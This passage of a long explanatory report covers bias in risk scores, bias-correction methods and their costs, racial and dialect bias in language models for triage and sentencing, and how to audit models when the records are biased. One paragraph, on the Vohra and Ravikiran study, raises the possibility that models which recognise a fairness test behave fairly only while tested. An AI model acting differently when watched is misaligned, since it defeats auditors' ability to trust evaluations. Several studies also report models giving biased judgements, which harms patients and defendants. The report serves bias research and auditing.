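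This reply is a good answer to the claim that removing the score would remove the bias, but a weaker one to abolitionists who want to jail fewer people, whoever makes the prediction. Illinois moved in this direction in 2023 by ending cash bail and limiting which charges can lead to detention, although its judges still have to decide who is dangerous. The reply also depends on outsiders being able to inspect the tool. They can inspect the PSA, but the company behind COMPAS publishes little about how its tool works. Even when a formula is public, outsiders can't tell from it how far arrests differ from actual crime.

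Courts have tended to treat the judge as the safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts that the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin (the latter in *Loomis*) both accepted risk scores at sentencing on the grounds that judges keep their discretion. Kentucky's experience suggests that discretion may not be enough, because judges' overrides widened the racial gap there. A court that uses a score should therefore record every override and its reason, and publish the totals by race.

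## Which corrections reduce bias, and what do they cost?

Developers can correct for bias before training by changing the data, during training by changing the objective the model is trained to optimise, or afterwards by changing the model's scores or decision thresholds. Many of these methods shrink the gap between groups that they target. Whether anyone is better off depends on why the gap existed and how the method shrank it.

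### Before training

The most direct corrections, which worked in the medical cases, are to use a better label, such as illness instead of cost, and to add data about under-represented groups. Other methods use the existing labels and records.

Reweighing keeps the records and changes how much each one counts. As Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, each person gets the weight

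w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The numerator is how common this combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, half are in B and 15% of everyone has the outcome: 5% are in B and have it, and 10% are in A and have it. B's positives therefore get a weight of 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.05 = 1.5, and A's get 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.10 = 0.75. The negatives get about 0.94 in B and 1.06 in A. After weighting, each group counts as 1,000 people with 150 positives.

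This makes sense if the gap between A's base rate of 20% and B's 10% is an error in the records. Even then, the predicted risks may be wrong. If doctors missed half of B's cases, the true rate is 20% in both groups, but the model's average predicted risk will be 15% in both. That is acceptable if a hospital only uses the scores to give places to the highest-risk patients, but it will mislead a doctor who reads a score as a probability.

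If the gap is real, reweighing distorts the scores. The weights multiply the odds of the outcome by 1.59 in group B and by 0.71 in group A. If the model can tell the groups apart, a patient with a true risk of 50% will get a score of 61% in B but 41% in A, so the scores are no longer calibrated within groups.

Developers can also limit the information a model receives. Isley and colleagues, who had added bias to the scores of applicants to a master's programme, first removed names, pronouns and other signs of sex from the applications. Given one man's and one woman's redacted application, another model still identified which was which 81% of the time. The researchers then worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 explicit criteria on matters such as coursework, work experience and recommendation letters. Language models graded each application on these criteria, and the prediction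 model used the grades instead of the text. Accuracy at identifying sex fell to 62%, where chance is 50%, and the swap test showed almost no bias, however much the researchers had added to the scores.

The rubric method assumes that experts can list what matters, and it doesn't protect against bias tied to a listed criterion. The researchers also simulated labels that favoured graduates in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men. The swap test still showed no bias, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the favouritism grew.

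### During training

A fairness constraint limits the gap between groups while the computer looks for an accurate model. With L(f) for the prediction error of model f, g(f) for the gap in, say, true positive rates, and ε for the largest gap the developer will accept, the task is to

minimise L(f), subject to |g(f)| ≤ ε.

Exponentiated gradient reduction, a common procedure, trains a model, measures the gap between groups, reweights the records to shrink it, and trains again. After many rounds, it picks one of the trained models at random for each prediction, so the same patient could get different answers on different runs. A simpler alternative minimises the error plus a penalty proportional to the gap. Both approaches measure the gap on the recorded labels, and the theorems on recovering the best rule from biased records show that this works only under strong assumptions.

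Adversarial learning trains two models against each other. A predictor learns to predict the label, while an adversary learns to predict each person's group from the predictor's internal features. Training adjusts the predictor to get the label right and make the adversary fail. If training succeeds completely, the predictions contain no information about the group, which guarantees demographic parity. Isley and colleagues warn that this can penalise a group whose members are better qualified on average. In medicine, it could hide a real difference in disease between groups. Some versions also give the adversary the label and aim for equalized odds instead.

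A score may be calibrated for women and for black patients but too low for older black women. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, therefore requires calibration, within a small margin, in a large collection of overlapping subgroups. The algorithm searches for a subgroup and a score where the predictions are too far off, changes those scores to match the observed outcomes, and searches again. Suppose 5% of all patients are in one subgroup and have a score of 30%, but 45% of them are ill. Raising their score to 45% lowers the model's mean squared error by 0.05 × 0.15² = 0.0011. The search must end, because each correction reduces the error by at least a minimum amount and the error can't fall below zero.

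Multicalibration can improve accuracy and calibration together. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) builds on an earlier result that developers can impose a group fairness constraint on a multicalibrated score afterwards without losing more performance than the constraint requires. But multicalibration needs a lot of data to cover small subgroups, and if doctors missed half of a subgroup's cases, it will calibrate the scores to the half they diagnosed.

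### After training

Recalibration by group also depends on correct outcome labels. Using records that the model hasn't seen, the developer replaces each score with the share of patients in that group with that score who had the outcome. If 45% of the women with a score of 30% became ill, their new score is 45%. This works well when the labels are correct but restores the bias when they are biased, and recalibrating a reweighed model on the original records would undo most of the reweighing.

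Hardt and colleagues proposed keeping the score and giving each group its own threshold. Suppose a calibrated score sorts two groups of 1,000 patients as follows:

| Score | Patients in A | Sick patients in A | Patients in B | Sick patients in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 200 | 150 | 60 | 45 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 15 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| 0% | 550 | 0 | 740 | 0 |

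With a single threshold of 50%, the hospital finds 180 of the 200 sick patients in A (90%) and 75 of the 100 in B (75%). Lowering B's threshold to 30% finds 15 more sick patients and raises B's true positive rate to 90%, matching A's, which satisfies equal opportunity. It also causes 35 more false alarms in B. The share of flagged patients who are sick therefore falls from 68% to 56% in B, while it stays at 72% in A.

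Real scores are rarely distributed this neatly, so the hospital may have to flag a random share of the patients scoring exactly at the threshold. It must also know each patient's group and be allowed to use it, but using it is often legally risky in the US.

Predictive parity needs a different method, because applying one threshold usually breaks it even when the score is perfectly calibrated. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) provides a method for a strict version of predictive parity. In this version, the share of flagged people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must the share of unflagged people who have it. The method finds which pairs of shares a decision rule can achieve for each group, making some decisions at random if necessary. It then picks the pair with the fewest errors that both groups can achieve.

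The constraint was tested on US credit scores, where a flag means that the lender expects repayment. Without the constraint, 91% of approved white applicants and 79% of approved black applicants would repay. Among refused applicants, 20% of white applicants and 13% of black applicants would repay. With the constraint, 91% of approved applicants and 23% of refused applicants would repay in both groups, and accuracy falls only from 88.2% to 86.8%.

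That looks cheap, but black applicants bear most of the cost. In any group,

base rate = share approved × share of approved who would repay + share refused × share of refused who would repay.

The base rate did not change, so these figures imply that the share of black applicants approved fell by roughly 15 percentage points, while the share of white applicants approved changed much less. The method made approval mean the same thing for both groups mainly by refusing more black applicants who would have repaid.

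On COMPAS scores, the most accurate rule of this kind flags black defendants with a score of 5 or more and applies a stricter, partly random rule to white defendants. This rule would widen the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica criticised.

### Levelling down

The hospital in the example could also have equalized the true positive rates by raising A's threshold to 75%. This would miss 30 more sick patients in A and help nobody in B. Yet it produces fewer errors than lowering B's threshold:

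| | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | False alarms | Missed patients | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 90% | 75% | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| Lower threshold for B | 90% | 90% | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| Higher threshold for A | 75% | 75% | 85 | 75 | 160 |

A developer who looks for the most accurate rule with equal true positive rates will therefore level down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) write in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that changes to the least certain cases generally reduce accuracy the least, and that some of these cases are in the better-served group. When they ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, the corrections narrowed the gaps partly by making results worse for the better-served group. Developers often report only the size of the gap, which conceals this loss.

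Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. A minimum true positive rate of 90% would rule out the higher threshold for group A. Weighting errors by their harm would also help. If missing a sick patient is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, lowering group B's threshold does less harm than raising group A's.

Limited places make it harder to avoid taking something from the better-served group. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that equal opportunity can then send most of the places to the group for which the model has the least information. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups are sick and a clinic has 20 places. Good records identify 20 people in group A with a 90% risk, while poor records give everyone in group B a 10% risk. Giving all the places to A would reach 18 sick people on average. To reach equal numbers of sick people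 in each group, the clinic must give 2 places to A and 18 to B, which would reach fewer than 4 in total on average.

They prove that this loss has no upper limit. Their alternative compares the number of sick people helped in each group with the number who could have been helped if that group had received every place. In the example, this gives each group 10 places and reaches 10 sick people. Better records for group B would help more than either rule.

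In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) looked for levelling down in practice. They compared 13 methods with a carefully tuned model that had no fairness correction, using seven image datasets. One contains about 10,000 images of skin lesions from younger and older patients. For each age group, they measured how often a random malignant lesion got a higher score than a random benign one. The figures for the better-served group follow from the other two columns:

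| Method | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.8% | 84.7% | 4.1 |
| Fairness penalty (MCDP) | 83.4% | 80.3% | 3.1 |
| Adversarial learning (LAFTR) | 87.9% | 81.7% | 6.2 |
| Randomly altered images (RandAugment) | 89.7% | 84.7% | 5.0 |
| Resampling (Bias Mimicking) | 89.5% | 86.5% | 3.0 |

The penalty narrowed the gap by making the model worse for both groups. It also raised the model's fairness scores on a 100-point scale, from 81 to over 99 for demographic parity and from 87 to over 99 for equalized odds. Someone who saw only those scores would not know that the model had become worse for both groups. Adversarial learning also made the model worse for both groups, and it widened the gap.

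Corrections did not always cause levelling down. Resampling helped both age groups and narrowed the gap between them. The same penalty improved results for both light and dark skin on another skin dataset. But another penalty, GapReg, harmed both groups on five of the seven datasets.

Training on randomly altered copies of the images worked best overall, with no sign of harm to either group on any dataset. In the skin-lesion data, only the group the model already served better benefited, so the gap between the groups grew. This is still an improvement, because one group gained without apparent harm to the other, but it would fail a test based only on the gap.

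### What clinical studies have found

Clinical studies report more encouraging results. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review published in June 2026 by Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, covered 35 studies that tried to correct bias in clinical models. Of these, 30 reported that the correction had reduced bias.

There are good reasons to discount that figure. The researchers in each study judged their own success, with no common standard for how much improvement was enough. None of them asked patients or doctors how large a reduction in bias would matter. Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published. All 35 studies used past records, and none tested a corrected model in clinical use.

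The count may also omit successes. The review lists two studies as having no observable effect, but in one of them, the study of the cost-based score by Obermeyer and colleagues, a better label removed most of the measured bias.

Gadhoumi and colleagues ended their review's search in November 2022 to cover the period before ChatGPT. Two studies from 2026 show what later work adds. Wang and colleagues used records of 366,825 outpatient episodes in which US clinics treated opioid addiction with medication. They predicted which patients would drop out, so that clinics could offer them reminders or counselling. About 60% of black patients' episodes and 53% of white patients' episodes ended in dropout. Among patients who didn't drop out, their most accurate model wrongly predicted that about 57% of black patients and 30% of white patients would.

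| Correction | Gap in false positive rate between black and white patients |
|---|---|
| None | 26.8 points |
| Reweighing | 3.2 points |
| Fairness constraint | 4.5 points |
| Group thresholds | 1.4 points |

These reductions are large, but part of the drop from group thresholds came from wrongly flagging more white patients. In some of the other experiments, error rates rose in both groups. Group thresholds also worked poorly for a neural network, leaving a gap of 19.9 points.

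It is also unclear whether closing the gap would help black patients. The uncorrected model flagged about 79% of the black patients who dropped out, compared with 56% of the white patients. If a flag leads to a friendly phone call, a false alarm does little harm, and a correction that flags fewer black patients may deny help to some who need it. Some of the false alarms weren't really false, because the study counted patients who died, went to jail or were expelled by the clinic as not having dropped out, even though their treatment had not succeeded.

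The other study, *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* by Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026), reports that corrections reduced sex bias without lowering accuracy. This evidence is weak because the study had only 757 participants, 157 of whom had Alzheimer's disease, and the uncorrected logistic regression already flagged men and women at almost the same rate. The most accurate corrected model was also the best of 100 versions that differed only in their random starting point.

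The abstract also describes a change in the ratio between the sexes' positive rates from 1.167 to 0.823 as a reduction in disparity. Equal rates would give a ratio of 1, so the correction reversed the disparity without making it smaller.

Both studies, like the older ones, used past records. A trial could randomly assign clinics to use the original or the corrected model and then compare patients' health between the two groups.

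### When the population changes

A correction depends on the population that supplied the data. Reweighing uses the recorded base rates, and group thresholds depend on how scores are distributed in each group. Suppose a second hospital records the outcome in 15% of both groups. Reweighing that hospital's data would give everyone a weight of 1, but a model trained on the first hospital's reweighed data would still push B's scores up and A's down.

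*MEDFAIR* (2022), an earlier comparison of methods for medical images, found no correction significantly better than ordinary training. Some methods that ranked above ordinary training on familiar data ranked below it on data from a new source. This fits the later results for chest X-ray models, whose fairness often did not carry over to new hospitals. A hospital that tests a corrected model on its own patients should probably repeat the test whenever its equipment or patient population changes.

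### Accuracy against the target

If the labels are biased, a correction can make a model less accurate on the records but more accurate about the world, so the lost accuracy that developers often describe as a drawback can be misleading. In the earlier example, a hospital had mislabelled half of the group B patients who needed care. Rejecting everyone in B produced 50 fewer errors than the best rule when measured against the hospital's records, but 150 more when measured against patients' actual needs.

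Isley and colleagues found the same reversal with real applications. Models that used the full text were better than the rubric model at predicting the biased scores, but worse at predicting the original ones. The researchers could check this only because they had added the bias themselves. Elsewhere, developers would need a sample of cases with trustworthy outcomes to make the same comparison. The test also favoured rubrics, because the programme's admissions staff had given the original scores and helped to write the criteria.

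This argument doesn't justify every loss of accuracy. If biopsies confirmed the labels in the skin-lesion data, the penalty that lowered both age groups' results made the model worse at finding cancer.

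## Do language models treat patients and defendants differently by group?

Language models sometimes treat people differently by group, but not always to the disadvantage of the group one would expect. In tests, they have recommended more urgent care for patients labelled as black, and harsher verdicts for defendants who write in African American English. Tests of newer models have mostly found small racial gaps or none, but these tests cover only some of the ways a text can reveal a person's race.

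A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then usually train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

This makes bias harder to fix than in the cost-based score for care management, where a better label removed most of it. A language model has no single label to replace, because every next word in its training text served as one. People also use the same model for many tasks, such as summarising a patient's file, suggesting a painkiller or drafting a court document, and a correction for one task may not reduce bias in another.

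Bias can enter a language model through its training text and later through the reward models used to tune it. African American English is under-represented in the text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that it makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and that filters remove it disproportionately often. The paper also cites evidence that reward models often score texts in this dialect lower, which is label bias if the scores reflect the dialect and not the quality of the answer.

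Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, describe a study of four commercial models from 2023, all of which repeated some debunked claims about race and medicine. Old medical textbooks and articles probably still contain such claims long after doctors have abandoned them.

### What a swap test can miss

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training text, so most researchers test its answers with counterfactual swaps, which change a person's group and keep the other facts the same. If a model rates a man with chest pain as more urgent when he is described as white than when he is described as black, the medical facts can't explain the difference.

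Differences between groups can still arise by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. In one study that Young and Matthews cite, a medical model changed its recommendation in 8.7% of repeated trials, and in 17.9% when the decision was about controlled drugs. If swapping race changes 9% of such a model's answers, most of those changes might have happened anyway. Researchers can check this by repeating the unchanged case. They can also look at the direction of the changes, because random ones should favour each group about equally often.

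A group label can also be medically relevant. Sickle cell disease is much more common among black Americans than white Americans, and a woman with abdominal pain may be pregnant. A doctor who ignored this would give worse care, so a model isn't always wrong to answer differently for different groups. Researchers therefore try to test models on cases where the label should not matter.

Passing a swap test doesn't prove that a model is fair, either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that bias can appear in a model's explanation even when the final answer stays the same. For example, the explanation might include an unfounded assumption that one patient won't take the prescribed medicine, and a doctor who reads it may treat that patient differently.

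Swapping the group label also leaves unchanged what other people have written about the patient. Young and Matthews cite an audit in which even a single sentence of stigmatising language shifted models towards less aggressive treatment. If doctors write such sentences more often about one group, a model can pass on their bias, and the swap won't reveal it.

### Omar and colleagues' emergency cases

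In April 2025, Omar and colleagues published a very large swap test in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background, such as race, gender, sexuality, income and housing. The medical facts stayed the same. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations about triage (how urgently a patient needs care), tests, treatment and mental health, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*

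The researchers compared the answers with doctors' judgements and with each model's answers to the same case without the patient's background. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as the cases warranted. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those labelled as low- or middle-income. These gaps remained after the researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons.

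One would expect the income gap if the models had learned from descriptions of ordinary care, in which richer patients get more tests. The racial gap fits that explanation less well, because a model that copied doctors who undertreat black patients would recommend urgent care for them less often, not more often. The results can't show where either gap came from, because the researchers tested the models' answers and not their training.

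Telling a model to avoid bias helped, but not reliably. Such instructions reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

### Teams of models

Some developers combine several copies of a model into a team, hoping that discussion will correct individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (*Disparity Laundering*, 2026) tested whether discussion also corrects bias. They took 120 real emergency cases from a database of hospital records and made versions that differed only in race. For example, "A 47-year-old male presents" became "A 47-year-old Black male presents". The models rated each patient's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

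They used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Before any discussion, five copies of a model answered each case separately, and the researchers took the middle answer as one reading. With repeated runs, this gave 1,440 readings per model:

| Model | Readings that changed when race changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
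| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |

Some of these changes must be random, but random changes would not favour the black version by about four to one. However, the readings all come from the same 120 cases, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent readings would be.

In the team experiments, the five copies exchanged answers in two rounds, and a final step combined their answers into one decision. The researchers tried four structures. In the first three, each copy received answers from all the others, from its two neighbours in a ring, or from only the previous copy in a chain. In the fourth, a central copy received answers from all the others, and they received only its answer.

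All 20 combinations of model and structure rated the black version more urgent on average. Across three runs of each combination, the gap favoured the black version in 57 of the 60 runs and was zero in the other three. Discussion could hide disagreement among the copies. In one case, three of the five copies at first rated the black version a full level more urgent than the white version. The other two had rated both versions the same, but then switched to match the majority.

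The researchers also tried three corrections. They told the final step to ignore race, removed every mention of race from the text that the final step received, or told every copy, as well as the final step, to recognise and set aside its own stereotypes. These averages over the 20 teams follow from the paper's results:

| Stage or correction | Average gap in urgency levels |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.044 |
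| Final decision, no correction | 0.044 |
| Fairness instruction at the final step | 0.045 |
| Race words removed at the final step | 0.044 |
| Every copy told to avoid stereotypes | 0.071 |

A gap of 0.044 is equivalent to rating about 44 more patients in every 1,000 one level more urgent when they are described as black than when they are described as white. Discussion did not change the average gap. Wang and colleagues emphasise that every model had at least one structure that widened its gap or left it as large, but this may be chance. Before discussion, when copies in all four structures had identical instructions, Mistral's gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the structures. That difference is larger than most of the changes after discussion.

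Removing the race words failed because the patient's race had already made each copy's rating slightly more urgent, and the final step combined those ratings. When the researchers asked two of the models to explain their answers, none of the 1,983 explanations in cases with different outcomes mentioned race. The instruction about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams, perhaps because it drew attention to race and the models overcompensated.

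The repair that worked gave each copy the same patient but varied the stated race (white, black, Hispanic, Asian or none). When every copy received all the others' answers, the gap between the copies with the black and white versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the original team's gap. The gap shrank by about a third to 100% in the ring and also in most of the teams with a central copy. In the chain, where the five versions never came together, it widened for three of the five models.

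These percentages describe disagreement within the team. The team's final decision could not depend on the patient's stated race, because the team received the same set of versions whatever that race was. Removing the race word from every copy's text would guarantee this too, and Wang and colleagues found this about as accurate. They suggest that mixed versions could still help when other details in the notes reveal race. A developer would then have to know which details to change, which is much harder than swapping one word.

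### Is more urgent care for one group unfair?

Wang and colleagues argue that the gap is harmful even though it favours black patients. Emergency departments have limited staff and beds, so moving one patient forward makes others wait. Unnecessary tests and admissions also carry risks. They think care should depend on patients' needs, not on who they are.

The best argument for the extra urgency is that patients with identical records are not always equally ill. Pulse oximeters, for instance, more often miss dangerously low oxygen in black patients. If a black patient and another patient both have a reading of 94%, a doctor therefore has good reason to worry more about the black patient. But this would justify extra urgency for patients with breathing problems, not for a black patient with a broken ankle. The models also gave Hispanic and Asian patients more urgent care in nearly all the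 teams, which suggests that they respond to minority labels in general.

The models' ratings were typically about one level away from those in the hospital's records, and the average error was nearly the same for the black and white versions. In four of the five models, the error was slightly lower for the black version, because the models tended to underestimate urgency and rated the black version as more urgent. Making black patients' ratings less urgent would therefore close the gap by making them less accurate. It would be better to find the patients of every race whose urgency the models underestimate.

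The hospital's ratings could also be biased, since they record a triage decision rather than how ill the patient turned out to be. If staff underestimated black patients' urgency, some of the models' apparent overestimates would be correct. Researchers could test this by checking which patients later needed intensive care or died.

Without such evidence, a race label is a poor basis for correcting past neglect. Using it increases care equally for patients whose needs doctors would have underestimated and patients they would have assessed correctly. More care also doesn't always help patients, since a gay man with a kidney stone, for example, gains nothing from an unnecessary psychiatric assessment.

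### Dialect and criminal sentences

A text can reveal a person's race without naming it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models tweets written in African American English and in Standard American English. In one experiment, the two sets had the same meaning, with sentences such as "I be so happy" in one and "I am so happy" in the other. The models had to judge the writer from prompts that never mentioned race.

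The researchers then made each tweet the only evidence in an imaginary trial. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% for defendants who used African American English and 62.1% for those who used Standard American English. In first-degree murder cases, where the models had to choose between life in prison and death, they chose death for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used Standard American English. The models also matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs.

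When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded with favourable words such as "brilliant", but they associated speakers of the dialect with words such as "lazy". A conventional test that swaps race labels could easily have missed this difference.

Hofmann and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Developers and the people who rate answers recognise open racism, so they filter it out of the training text and mark it down in preference training, but few of them check for prejudice against a dialect. The difference between GPT-3, which had no preference training, and GPT-3.5, which had some, supports this. GPT-3.5's explicit descriptions of African Americans were more favourable, but its judgements of the dialect had not clearly improved. Larger models were better at processing the dialect but more prejudiced against its speakers.

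The percentages don't predict real verdicts, because no court would convict someone on the basis of an unrelated tweet. The averages also include small models from 2019 that nobody would use for legal work. But the difference went in the same direction for nearly every model, and tests with other dialects and with misspelled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard English could not explain it.

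Later work found the same prejudice in newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, matched in meaning, for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the tweets in African American English less favourably, and the gap generally grew when they rated both tweets in a pair together. This matters for any task that compares people, such as ranking job applicants. Training one of the models to give both tweets the same rating reduced the gap for about half the traits and increased it for others. The three models, which include Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 respond to dialect.

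The largest sentencing test comes from China. For *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) produced 177,100 versions of 1,100 court documents by changing details such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or education, or whether the trial was open to the public. They had 16 models choose prison terms. To avoid penalising legitimate distinctions, they left out cases in which the law makes a detail relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case.

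The study found bias in all the models, and it was stronger for personal characteristics than for other details. Neither a model's size nor its release date had a significant effect. Models whose sentences were closer to those of the human judges tended to be more biased, as one would expect if the models had inherited the judges' bias.

Hu and colleagues also explain why equal accuracy can hide such bias. Suppose judges sentenced both men and women to 150 months for the same crime, and a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. Its average error is 50 months for both, although the sentences it predicts for women are twice as long. Hu and colleagues studied Chinese criminal sentences, and Hofmann and colleagues tested imaginary verdicts. Neither team tested bail decisions or legal advice, where the errors could differ.

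### Do the gaps persist in 2026?

Wang and colleagues published their results in October 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025. Two other studies from autumn 2026 included newer models, and both found much less evidence of racial bias.

Young and Matthews examined pain treatment, where doctors have often undertreated minority patients. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including Beam, an open-weight model Reflection AI had released a month earlier. The patients were white, black, Hispanic or Asian men and women. Some versions of the prompt stated the patient's race and sex, while others indicated them only through a name. The researchers used six cases of their own and 50 written by a doctor.

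None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In the 50 doctor-written cases, the largest difference in estimated pain was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Six comparisons were significant when the researchers corrected only for the tests within one configuration, and all six favoured black patients. The results are therefore compatible with a small shift in the same direction as in triage.

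The evidence on opioids is less precise. In 229 of 238 comparisons, the researchers could rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points in how often a model offered the drug. Some gaps in treatment by human clinicians are close to that size. In one emergency department study they cite, 45% of women and 56% of men got an opioid. The cases may also have been too clear-cut for race to matter, since the doctor who wrote them thought every patient should be offered an opioid.

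The choice of model affected the recommended opioid dose far more than the patient's race did. For the same white male patients, one configuration recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. A hospital that checked only for racial gaps could miss this difference and approve either configuration.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, three commercial (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). They changed only the names in job applications, loan files and emergency cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the order in which candidates were listed affected their ranking at least as much as race did, and those listed first gained about a tenth of a place.

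When four otherwise identical files differed only in the person's name, the models always ranked them equally. But when asked later what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A model that recognizes a test might rank people equally during the test but not in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also compared files of different quality, which hid the purpose of the test. The models then volunteered that it was a test of fairness or bias only 2% of the time, and there was still no significant racial gap.

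Their triage results are less certain. With only 12 emergency cases, they could have missed a gap as small as the one Wang and colleagues found. A name is also a weak clue to race.

Racial gaps in medical recommendations therefore seem small in the 2026 models tested so far, at least when a label or a name indicates the patient's race. Neither study varied dialect, income or housing, but there are reasons to test these next. Young and Matthews cite a recent triage audit that compared models' decisions with what later happened to patients. It found harmful changes in priority when the notes mentioned homelessness, drug use or a psychiatric history, but none from race, language or insurance.

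## How can bias be audited when the records are biased too?

An auditor who tests a model only against biased records can pass an unfair model or fail a fair one. The usual remedy is to collect trustworthy outcomes for a sample of people, but comparing small groups precisely can require more people than ever pass through one hospital or court.

### The order of an audit

Suppose a hospital buys a model that flags patients for a kidney test. An audit could go through seven steps:

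1. Name the decision and the harm. The decision is whom to invite for a test, and the main harm is that someone with kidney disease gets no invitation.
2. Name the target, which is having kidney disease, not having a diagnosis on file.
3. Test the label. The hospital tests a random sample of patients from each group and checks how many of the cases it finds were already on file.
4. Choose the fairness criterion. Because the harm is a missed illness, the hospital compares true positive rates.
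5. Compare the groups, giving each group's own rate as well as the gap, with a margin of error.
6. Test the model in the place of use. The hospital runs it on its own patients, and checks whether staff send the invitations and whether patients come.
7. Monitor the results, and repeat the comparison whenever the model, the laboratory or the patient population changes.

Auditors should complete the first four steps before calculating any gap between groups. Fairness definitions conflict, so an auditor who chooses one after seeing the results can often find one that the model passes. Reporting each group's rate, and not only the gap, also makes it possible to detect levelling down, where the gap shrinks because results get worse for the better-off group.

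### How a biased label misleads

Skipping the third step can reverse the audit's result. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in group B have kidney disease, but doctors have diagnosed only 100 of them. One model flags exactly the 200 sick patients. Another has learned to reproduce the recorded diagnoses and flags exactly the 100 diagnosed patients.

| | Perfect model | Model that copies the records |
|---|---|---|
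| Patients flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value, by the records | 50% | 100% |
| False positive rate, by the records | 11% (100 of 900) | 0% |
| True positive rate, by the records | 100% | 100% |
| Actual true positive rate | 100% | 50% |

If doctors diagnosed every case in group A, both models look perfect for that group. An auditor relying on the records would conclude that the model that makes no errors gives group B too many false alarms, and would find no fault with the model that misses half of B's cases.

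The true positive rate is less fragile than the other two measures because it stays about the same if doctors miss cases purely at random. But a model can learn to repeat these misses only if the missed patients look different from the diagnosed ones, perhaps because they rarely see a doctor. In that case, the true positive rate calculated from the records is misleading too.

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, measured what they call the "biased ruler" effect on MRI scans of breast cancer. Each scan came with two outlines of the tumour, one from expert radiologists and one from software. The software's outlines were worse for younger women. The researchers trained a model on the experts' outlines, using 349 patients from each of three age groups, and scored its own outlines from 0 (no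 overlap with the reference) to 1 (perfect overlap). They then trained a second model on the software's outlines:

| Trained on | Scored against | Aged 40 or under | Aged 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert outlines | Software outlines | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Expert outlines | Expert outlines | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Software outlines | Expert outlines | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

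Scoring the first model against the software's outlines made the age gap look 40% larger than it was. Training on those outlines widened the real gap by 66%, because younger patients lost about twice as much accuracy as older ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because each gap has a margin of error of about 0.03, based on the paper's standard deviations.

Better labels did not remove the gap, and a gap of 0.036 remained when each age group had the same number of easy and hard cases. The researchers suspect that tumours in younger women, which were larger and more varied in these data, are harder to outline.

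### Finding better labels

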